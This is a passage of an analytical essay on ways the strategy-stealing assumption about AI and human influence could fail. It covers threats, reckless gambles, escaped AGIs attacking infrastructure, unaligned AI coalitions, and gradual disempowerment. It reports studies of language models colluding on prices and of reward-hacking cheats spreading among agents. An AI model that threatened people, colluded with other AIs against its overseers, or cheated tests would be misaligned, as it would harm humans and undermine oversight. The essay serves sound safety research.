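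The split also depends on how each side values resources, because a side that would be nearly satisfied with a small share has more reason to settle for one. People might care much more about getting the first half of the universe than the second. If the value of resources to humans grew only as the square root of the amount, while the AI valued every unit equally, the AI would get two thirds of everything by making its threat.

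### Should humans give in?

If the AI carried out the threat, it would lose its own 1%. Once humans had refused, it would have no reason to do so unless it valued destruction or had made itself unable to back down. The research group Forethought expects that some groups could rule out backing down by modifying themselves or making binding commitments. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, threats might be quite hard to prevent, and a future in which some groups carried them out could be worse than nothing.

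Humans have to weigh the demand against the chance that the threat is real. If the AI demands half of everything, giving in leaves them with 50 units. Refusing leaves them with 99 if the AI is bluffing and none if it isn't, so refusing is better on average when the chance of destruction is below 49.5%. If the AI demands only 10 extra units, that chance must be below about 10% for refusing to be better. A moderate demand can therefore succeed even if people mostly doubt the threat.

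Humans could try to remove the incentive to make threats by committing never to give in, since an AI that knew this for certain would have nothing to gain from a threat. But the commitment would have to be extremely reliable. An AI that binds itself to carrying out its threat risks the 1 unit it has for a chance to end up with 50, so on average it gains if there is more than a 2% chance that humans will give in. A party that already held 40 units would need a chance of more than 80%. It would be better to keep any small group from acquiring the means to destroy everything.

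### A game in which the cautious player surrenders

Caution can be a disadvantage even if nobody makes a threat. A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption gave the example of a game that at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A wants to win but would also be fairly happy if B won, while B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
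| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If B passes too, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth only 1.5, so B will press it. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though A moves first and has every option B has.

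If A cared only about winning, A would press the button and win 60% of the time. A loses influence because A would rather let B win than see the world destroyed. The outcome is still efficient, since no other outcome would be better for both players. So easy bargaining, which Christiano's first premise relies on, doesn't guarantee that influence stays proportional to resources.

One defender of the assumption replied that if alignment were fully solved, the total value to be divided would be nearly fixed for people who care mostly about resources in the distant future. This is plausible when the parties are dividing up distant stars, but less plausible while one of them can still prevent anyone from reaching those stars.

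### Gambling with the world

The eighth failure is recklessness. A technology might multiply its user's resources by ten but have a 20% chance of destroying everything. If an AI with 1 unit out of 100 used it successfully, the AI would have 10 out of 109, or 9.2%. With an 80% chance of success, the gamble raises the AI's expected share from 1% to about 7.3%, even though the AI could lose everything.

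If humans with 99 units used the technology successfully, they would have 990 out of 991 units, or 99.9%. But allowing for the chance of failure, their expected share would fall from 99% to about 80%. They could copy the AI's strategy, but they would be worse off.

The AI might also use the technology more than once:

| Successful uses by the AI | Chance that the world survives | AI's share if it does | AI's expected share | Humans' expected share |
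|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 64% | 50.3% | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 91.0% | 46.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 99.0% | 40.6% | 0.4% |

The AI does best by stopping after three uses, when it would have most of the resources and more to lose than to gain.

An agent doesn't need unusual values to find this attractive. Anyone who cares only about their own share and holds less than about 78% of all resources, including each of the 99 human groups in Christiano's example, would gain on average from using the technology once. If all 100 parties used it once and their risks were independent, their shares would stay equal, but the world would have about a one in five billion chance of surviving.

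Caring about other people changes the decision. If a human group with 1% of influence valued other people's 98% a quarter as much as its own, it would do slightly better to leave the technology alone. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore at risk from selfish humans as well as from AI.

Christiano thought recklessness was probably not a major problem because causing extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose. If few useful technologies carry a large risk of accidental extinction, reckless agents will have few gambles to take. This argument is reasonable for most technologies, but it doesn't cover someone who risks a war for political gain, or an AI developer who releases a system without knowing whether it will obey.

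Dai pointed out that some people might also want to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and might build AI for that purpose. People who want an empty universe don't need to gather influence or keep anything safe. Christiano agreed that they have an advantage, and that this might deserve a separate place on the list.

### Values that favour consumption

Carlsmith's 2025 talk extends the problem to agents that routinely destroy resources. Agents with "locust-like" values want to grow and consume as fast as possible, so they might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip-maximising AI, by contrast, wants to keep the galaxy's matter to make paperclips.

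Locusts therefore gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, though such an agreement could end an ordinary race to settle space. Likewise, a side that likes building weapons for their own sake gains nothing from an agreement to slow an arms race.

Locusts also have an advantage in the economic model of an ordinary race. Suppose two parties each own half of one galaxy and divide a second in proportion to the resources each burns. If both want to keep their resources, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy.

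If one party is instead locusts that burn everything they own, the other party does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then wins 29% of the second galaxy and ends up with about 0.59 of a galaxy, while the locusts win the other 71%. If it burned everything too, it would win half of the second galaxy but have nothing left of the first, so it would end up with only 0.5.

It is unclear whether such agents will exist. Carlsmith admitted that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the rival's values, because the assumption looks weak if it has to hold against every imaginable value system. But competition might favor the values that make agents reckless or threatening. Agents that begin to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it for something else, and pass their values on to more successors.

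A future dominated by such agents might still have some value. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that intelligent would be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that kindness to the weak would survive, and thinks it plausible that completely unrestrained competition would be very bad.

### Means that good people reject

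Good values can also be a handicap if they rule out some ways of winning. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that will lie and steal to get resources, competing with people who won't. People might also refuse a strategy because it directly causes what they want to prevent. If the most productive factories ran on the labour of suffering digital minds, someone who wanted to win in order to prevent suffering would cause it by copying those factories.

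Dai suggested in 2019 that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose a cruel method so that humans wouldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Humans don't have to use the same method, so the AI would need one that worked better than every acceptable alternative.

Carlsmith doubts that we can tell from history whether acceptable alternatives are good enough. Free countries have competed well over the past century, but that is a short time to test political systems, and societies run by AI might work very differently. If dictatorships could get from AI the initiative that free countries get from their citizens, they might overcome a weakness they have had until now.

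People who stop to think may also lose to those who don't. Someone who carefully studies a dangerous technology might find that it carries a 20% risk and decide not to use it, while a rival who assumes the risk is 0.5% goes ahead, even if that rival has 99% of the world's resources to lose. The rival might regret the decision after thinking it through, but would already have used the technology by then.

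Agents with bad values can have any of these handicaps too. A cruel AI might refuse to damage something it wants, or have strict rules of its own. A listener at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that many of the asymmetries could therefore favour either side. Carlsmith agreed that they depend on the rival, but still thought that good people would have to be ruthless in many ways to keep up with some rivals.

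### Is space easier to defend?

Locusts would matter less if the first party to reach a galaxy could defend it with a small fraction of its resources. This might be possible because galaxies are so far apart that attacking one quickly takes a lot of resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%. If locusts would take everything in the other 20% of cases, ignoring them would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

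The estimate is one person's guess, and Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about wars between galaxies. The commenter also had a doubt, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders could have to use less efficient ones.

Arriving first also matters more when defence is easy. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 101 million years to cover 100 million light years. At 99.9%, it would arrive about 910,000 years earlier but need roughly 3.5 times the energy. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would save only another 90,000 years and more than triple the energy again.

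People who expect little waste argue that a tiny share of a galaxy's energy would be enough to reach nearly the maximum speed, so burning the rest would hardly help. A critic replied that locusts could spend the rest on more ships and on warships to escort them. Whether the extra energy would help depends on how far probes can travel in one trip and how quickly settlers can turn a star into fuel, and nobody knows either.

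Physics might also allow weapons that distance gives no protection against. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered space would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate thought there was about a 40% chance that someone could cause it deliberately. If so, a group with few resources could threaten everyone within reach, and the others might have to watch every settlement to stop it.

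### Can good AI protect the world from bad AI?

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs, compared with a defender, for an attack to succeed. It matters on Earth much sooner. A balance that favours attackers wouldn't by itself refute the strategy-stealing assumption, because humans could attack first. But they might be unwilling to attack, or not know that they have an enemy.

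In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AI might not be enough. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly anything a person's mind can. One developer's success at alignment doesn't stop another from building an AGI that escapes control. The escaped system can then attack a world that already has nuclear weapons and insecure computers, while defenders need time and other people's cooperation to make that world safer.

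A defensive AI might find a flaw in the software of 10,000 power stations in an afternoon, but their owners would still have to install the repair. If 99% of them did so within a week, an attacker could still attack the other 100. The defensive AI could install the repair itself only by breaking into other people's computers.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Herd thought Byrnes's scenario was less likely, expecting AGI to follow instructions and its first owners to avoid catastrophic attacks. In Herd's view, the danger would come later, as more people acquired AGI that could improve itself. One of them could tell it to hide, build factories and develop weapons until it was ready to take over.

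Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins. If each owner had an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with 100. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided nuclear war so far, but there are only nine of them.

Herd had said that no one would easily manage a protective first move, one that stops anyone else from building dangerous AGI. One reader saw a contradiction with Herd's claim that the first attacker can win, since a well-meaning owner should then be able to move first and stop everyone else. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make both moves possible, but expected decent people to hesitate longer before risking mass destruction, leaving the first move to the worst owner. After the discussion, Herd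 thought the first groups with AGI would probably see the danger and try to act before it spread.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) describes a legal asymmetry. An attacking AI can steal money and copy itself onto any computer it can break into, while a defensive AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law because they are responsible for what it does. If the attacker could take over without doing anything illegal, defenders might have no right to stop it. But defenders can work openly with the police, employ staff and use public funds, and a government could give its AI wider powers than a company's AI would have.

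The post recommends several layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses. If each of three independent layers missed half of all attacks, only one attack in eight would get through. But layers in one area don't protect another. If defenders had a 90% chance of holding each of five areas, and losing any one would allow a takeover, they would have only a 59% chance of holding all five.

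In the post's speculative ratings, attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while in most other areas the balance is unclear or depends on the circumstances. Advanced AI could help attackers by designing new diseases or finding flaws in software, and it could help defenders by detecting outbreaks sooner or proving that a program has no flaws of certain kinds. The post concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, so a world with many powerful AIs could be in danger even after researchers have solved alignment.

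These arguments can understate one advantage defenders have, which is that they may need to notice an attack at only one of its stages. If an attack took 20 steps and each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the attacker would have about a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. Larger attacks usually need more steps, and the prospect of punishment could deter anyone who expected to be caught.

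An AI that worked underground or far from Earth, as Herd imagines, might be much harder to notice. Deterrence also fails if no one survives to punish the attacker, or if the attacker has nothing it would mind losing.

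## What if unaligned AIs act together and humans do not?

In the ninth failure on Christiano's list, the unaligned AIs that hold 1% of the world's resources form a single coalition, while the humans who hold the other 99% stay divided into many competing groups. If large coalitions use resources more efficiently than small ones, the AIs' share grows, even without threats or weapons.

### Merging goals

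Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. They can build a third AI whose goal is to spend 60% of whatever it gains on paperclips and 40% on staples, and give it everything they own. They bargain once, over the percentages, and then have no reason to argue about who runs a factory or to check that the other is keeping its promises.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs in this position to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because managers and employees have interests of their own. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs.

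People who want flexible influence can't merge in this way, because they don't yet know what goal to write down. If two families pool their savings to build a power station, they need a way to decide, for as long as the venture lasts, who runs it, when to sell it, and what happens if one family wants to spend the profits on something the other hates. A human movement with one precise aim would have the same advantage over everyone else that the AIs have.

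In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a competitive alignment method must also preserve an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs. An AI that lets its owner shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because the owner would then have power over the merged AI. If merging is valuable, staying out of mergers is a recurring alignment tax.

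The post also questions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that robots might respect people's property because they would use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. AIs that can merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace with each other.

### When larger groups grow faster

Taylor's theorem requires each of the majority's groups to coordinate as well as the rival does. If unaligned AIs with 1% of resources act as one agent, each group of humans with 1% must do so too. Such a group would contain about 80 million people if resources were spread evenly.

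Suppose a group with 0.01 units of resources grows by 20% a year, and every tenfold increase in starting size adds 5 percentage points. The AI coalition has 1 unit, so it grows by 30% a year. Humans have 99 units, and their share depends on how they organise:

| Human groups | Growth per year | Human share after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 groups with 0.01 units each | 20% | 95.2% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
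| 990 groups with 0.1 units each | 25% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 66.2% |
| 99 groups with 1 unit each | 30% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| One group with 99 units | 40% | 99.8% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Humans have to form groups as large as the AI coalition, but they don't have to unite completely. The table keeps each growth rate fixed. If rates kept rising as groups grew, the AIs would overtake the small groups sooner.

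The result also depends on how much size matters. If a tenfold increase added only half a percentage point, the AI coalition would take about 550 years to catch up with the 9,900 small groups. Christiano thought the problem was limited by how much efficiency a large coalition gains from its size, and by how well people who want flexible influence can govern what they own together.

AI may make size matter more. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model. If prices stay the same, its output more than doubles. Smaller groups can get some of this benefit by renting a large developer's best model, if the developer is willing to rent it out.

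### Companies without conflicts of interest

Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, yet they usually stop growing eventually. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to the cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might disagree, and 100 employees form 4,950. Managers hide mistakes, departments fight over budgets, and owners pay auditors to find out what is happening. If all the workers were AIs that did what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger.

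Such companies could also gain by merging with monopolies in other industries. Suppose a country's only steelmaker supplies its only carmaker. The steel for one car costs 20 to produce, there are no other costs, and the carmaker sells 100 − *P* cars at a price of *P*. If each company maximises its own profit, the steelmaker charges 60 for each car's steel and the carmaker charges 80 for each car. They sell 20 cars and earn 1,200 between them. A merged company would get the steel at its production cost of 20, sell 40 cars at 60 each and earn 1,600.

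Rohin Shah objected in the comments that conflicting interests aren't the only obstacle. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled because their plans were too big and complicated to understand, and explaining such a plan to loyal AIs might take a lot of work too. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only where working together was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger obstacle. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that agents with identical values could still coordinate badly.

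They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected existing laws to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and worried more about governments that escape their citizens' control. Dai thought a country that put its whole economy under one AI would outgrow the others and pressure them to follow. When Shah asked why an inefficient country would disappear, Dai answered that it would survive but fall behind in resources and have little say in the distant future.

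Dai's argument also applies to aligned AI. Each of 99 human groups could match a unified rival if copies of one AI ran the group for its sole leader. Humans would keep their 99%, but the other 80 million or so people in each group would depend on their leader's goodwill. A group can avoid this only if its AI answers to many people, which brings back the problem of governing a joint venture.

Loyal copies would also be good at keeping secrets. A reader of Dai's post quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that an AI would have no unhappy employees for competitors to bribe. This would make it harder for humans to learn the AI coalition's plans, which Taylor's majority needs to know.

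### How could people pool their influence?

Christiano suggested several ways for people to combine their resources without first agreeing on what they want, including a lottery. If 1,000 people with 0.001 units each draw lots for the whole pot, the winner has 1 unit and can act as a single agent. The participants have to trust that the draw is fair and that the losers will hand over their resources, but they don't have to trust the winner, who owes them nothing. Each person's expected share stays the same, but 999 of them end up with no influence, which few people would accept unless they expected the winner to want much the same things.

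People could instead invest together and divide the proceeds equally. Their AI would only have to increase the total, and each of the 1,000 could later spend a thousandth of it as they liked. This requires honest accounts and confidence that nobody will seize the proceeds before they are divided. It works well for money and computers, but people can't divide the command of an army or a seat in government into a thousand useful pieces.

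Some members may also object to how the venture uses its resources. Christiano's third remedy is to let members vote to overrule certain uses. For example, they could block an AI's proposal to buy a weapons factory. Members would have to trust that the votes are counted correctly, that the AI will obey the result, and that a majority won't use its votes against a minority. An individual veto would protect minorities better, but it could let one member stop the venture from acting while its rivals kept growing.

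The last remedy is a trusted third party that holds the resources and enforces the agreement, much as a solicitor holds the deposit on a house. An AI could do this for millions of people at once. The ninth failure assumes that researchers have solved alignment, so it should be possible to build an AI that does this faithfully. But people would be trusting it with everything, so each of them would still need good evidence that this particular AI served the agreement and not whoever built it.

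These arrangements are most useful to people who want flexible influence, because nearly everyone can agree that more resources are better than fewer. They seem good enough to let large groups of people act together, though probably more slowly and with more disputes than a merged AI. Companies and pension funds already use the simplest parts of these arrangements when they invest jointly, share the proceeds and vote on a few important questions.

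Humans could also follow Christiano's other suggestion and stop the AIs instead of matching them. Agreeing to shut down an AI coalition takes much less coordination than running a world-sized company together. Suppose the shutdown would take 2 units of resources, and there are 99 groups with 1 unit each. If they split it equally, each would contribute about 2% of what it has, while a single group wouldn't have enough to do it alone.

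But every group would prefer to let the others contribute, and the AIs could offer cheap goods to any group that left them alone. Humans also have to know that the coalition exists. If they do, they probably have time to act, since even the 9,900 small groups in the example still hold 95% of resources after 20 years.

### Would unaligned AIs be unified?

The case for merging assumes that an AI can write down its goal and show it to others. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that future AIs may have no explicit goals, in which case they could no more merge their goals than humans could. Showing each other their code might not help either. The post compares this to people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. A program that can copy itself to another country may also be able to break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a person could.

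AIs could be unified without merging if they were alike from the start. Hubinger expected this partly because training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one. A competitor that trains its own will probably follow a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and the faults of one generation may carry over.

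If the similarity extends to alignment, aligned and unaligned AIs will seldom exist at the same time. Either nearly all AIs would work for people or nearly none would, so humans with 99% of the resources might never face unaligned AIs that hold the other 1% and act together. If nearly none worked for people, the situation would be far worse than the ninth failure, because humans would have no aligned AI to help them copy anyone's strategy.

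Shah doubted that similar algorithms would lead to similar goals, because companies further train their models for different jobs. He also noted that humans are built very much alike and still fight. Even exact copies can be rivals. Two copies of an AI that wants more paperclips in the world have reason to cooperate, but if each copy wants the highest score for itself, they will compete. Copies that serve different people will also come into conflict when those people do. Similarity therefore helps AIs unite mainly when their goals don't refer to themselves or their users.

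### Collusion and cooperation in experiments

Nobody has tested a group of AIs that have long-term goals of their own, but experiments have shown how current models behave together. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four language models set prices as competing sellers for 200 rounds. Each was told only to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, and they couldn't communicate. The competitive price was about 1.33 and the monopoly price was about 2.05.

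Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive, although the market with one seller of each kind was. AIs therefore don't need to be identical to cooperate. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

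In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit led the sellers to collude sooner and more strongly. In both experiments collusion was profitable for every seller, as it is for human sellers, so it is no evidence that the AI sellers shared a goal.

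Agents cooperate less reliably when they can gain by betraying each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. But models from the same company can still differ widely. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

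The final round of these games is the most informative for an alliance of AIs. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten, then never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. An alliance of agents like Gemini 3 Pro would hold only while its members could punish betrayal, and might collapse just as they were about to win. Affonso tested the strongest models only once in each setting, against simple fixed strategies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

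Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason often left others to contribute to a shared benefit. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. Similarity may help, since *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which repeated play sustained cooperation less well when the players differed. These results count against the idea that capable AIs will automatically join forces, but they come from models playing for points, and AIs that shared a lasting goal would have a much better reason to cooperate.

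### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also come to behave alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong. Agents could be honest and either fail the test or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

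When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

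This is strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread through a group whose members mostly behave well alone. A company that tested its AIs one at a time would miss it. But each agent copied a trick that helped it pass its own test. They weren't working towards a common end, and none gave anything up for the others.

The habit also faded quickly. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat did cheat more on a new problem, 70% of the time compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

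The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

To look for the unity Christiano had in mind, researchers would have to let agents agree to sacrifice their own reward so that other agents could gain resources for a later task. They could then let the agents break the agreement undetected, and see whether copies of one model kept it more often than agents running different models did.

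## What if human values change or humans spend on other things?

Humans could lose influence over the long-run future because of what they want, even if nobody attacks or threatens them. People want holidays and hospitals now, they refuse some ways of making money, and their grandchildren may not share their aims. By contrast, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips for a billion years has no reason to spend anything on present pleasures.

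### Spending on the present

To illustrate the eleventh failure on the list, Christiano imagined an AI that has 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in influencing the long-run future, while humans have 99% and invest only a tenth of their share. Humans then invest 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI invests 1%, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence.

Christiano thought this would be a one-time loss. The money humans set aside for the future can grow as fast as the AI's, so the shares stay the same after the initial drop. But this depends on who saves. Suppose investments return 10% a year. The table compares two worlds. In one, a tenth of people, who hold a tenth of human wealth, reinvest all their returns and everyone else spends theirs. In the other, everyone reinvests a tenth of their returns.

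| Years | AI's share of wealth if a tenth of people save everything | AI's share of wealth if everyone saves a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 98.1% |

If everyone saves a tenth, human wealth grows by only 1% a year and the AI overtakes it after about 54 years. The loss Christiano describes is therefore a one-time loss only if some people save as single-mindedly as the AI does. Those people would also end up with nearly all human influence.

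A majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers, as Christiano suggested. If a government took half of all savings and returned the money in proportion to each side's original resources, and people saved what they received, the AI's share would fall from 9.2% to 5.1%. But human savers would pay most of the tax, and an AI that had hidden its wealth would pay nothing.

Wei Dai found this answer "too glib". People might conclude, after enough thought, that they should have cared much more about the long term. If most of what matters lies in the distant future, even a one-time loss could forfeit much of it. An AI that followed the preferences people would have on reflection might warn them of this, but they could ignore it.

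People would lose far more by handing their resources to an unaligned AI. Christiano added this as a twelfth failure. In the example, if humans gave the AI the nine tenths they don't invest, it would have 90.1 units to their 9.9, or about 90% of the influence.

Scruples about how to gain resources can also put people at a disadvantage by slowing their growth every year, like a recurring alignment tax. A majority can reduce this disadvantage by turning its scruples into laws that bind everyone, though it would have to enforce those laws against the AI.

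The tenth failure, simulations, could also affect how much is worth saving. If many civilisations like ours are computer simulations that someone will soon switch off, investing for the distant future may be pointless in most of them. But an aligned AI can take this possibility into account just as well as an unaligned one can.

### Descendants who want something else

Suppose a 16th-century noble wants his family to keep its rank and his country to keep its faith, so he invests well and leaves everything to his heirs. Five centuries later, his descendants may be rich, but also atheists who vote to abolish titles. If each generation kept 90% of the previous one's aims, only about 17% of his original aims would survive after 17 generations. A rival whose values never changed would have an advantage that the noble could not copy.

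Christiano had good reason to worry less about human descendants than about AI. Descendants have bodies and emotions similar to ours, and they can learn from earlier generations' arguments. The noble might even have accepted some of his heirs' views if he had heard the case for them. These reassurances don't apply to a paperclip-maximising AI.

The reassurance weakens if people's values stop developing in the familiar way. Parents might choose their children's temperaments, or a government might design an AI tutor that teaches every child to admire that government. Culture could also become alien without anyone planning it or trying to persuade anyone.

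Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that culture has always needed people to carry it. A movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems create and pass on most ideas, a movement could keep spreading after it had ruined every human who believed in it. Ideas might also change too fast for people to learn which ones are dangerous.

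Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations that users shared ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and developers now usually modify their products to prevent it. People can still correct this kind of pattern as long as they control the models and notice the problem.

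### Institutions with their own agendas

The third failure can occur within a single generation. People act through companies, governments and charities, which can pursue goals that none of their members chose. A hospital might put more and more effort into meeting its targets, even though every doctor in it would rather treat the sickest patients. Christiano saw this as a second alignment problem, alongside AI alignment. Competition could make it worse, because it is easier to build effective institutions around some values than others.

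But Christiano thought of institutions as weaker than people. A hospital can't think or act without its staff, who know more than its rules cover and can refuse an order, tell a journalist or campaign for change. Aligned AI could help them do so, but it could also replace them, and the hospital could then run without anyone who might object.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this replacement could make humanity permanently lose its influence, even if AI improves slowly and no AI tries to seize power. People keep economies and governments serving their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts. But governments and companies also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives their leaders a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did all of this work better and more cheaply, that reason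 would disappear.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because governments that depend less on taxpayers tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. If it also had automated police, it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

Competition can cause this without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human generals may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If wages disappear, a government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their tax revenue.

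In the milder outcome, people are rich by today's standards but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Handing over decisions doesn't have to lead to either outcome, because people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change their minds. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. At that stage, influence would move mostly from some people to others, and those who gained it could still change course.

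### Would people notice and act?

Critics have replied that people with aligned AI would foresee the danger. A shareholder could ask an AI where the company was heading, get an honest answer and vote for something else. Even if people didn't cooperate, each could have an AI protect their own share of resources, as in the strategy-stealing argument.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this case most fully. People would lose their wages, but the income would still go to the people who own the companies and computers. Only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and a truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose power. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

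Kulveit and colleagues answer in their paper that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making it harder for people to coordinate. One of them added in a later discussion that even a perfect personal AI might not solve problems that people have to solve together. If several countries in an arms race had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or race to make binding threats. The coauthor wasn't sure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Good advice also works only if enough people follow it. If half the world's leaders ignored a warning about delegating too much, the other half might still have to delegate to keep up.

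Another of them questioned whether AI would work for individuals at all, because companies and governments will deploy most of it and may align it with the institution instead of the people nominally in charge. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. A reader objected that English kings knew they were losing power, since Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was beheaded.

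Ownership may also be less secure than the critics assume. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. People who live entirely on investments depend on the state to protect their property, and if they lose it, they can't go back to work.

The critics have a strong argument against the claim that every human would lose influence. But it gives most people little assurance that they would keep theirs, because the strategy-stealing assumption doesn't determine how humans divide their share.

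*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a more plausible route to losing everything. AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power, and about 20 companies compete to sell it. The people who delegate most to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI deserves resources of its own or that the distant future doesn't matter. They then prefer AI that doesn't warn them. But this would take years, during which millions of AI systems could work on alignment. Those systems might fix the problem, or they might turn out to be so misaligned that the danger was an ordinary AI takeover.

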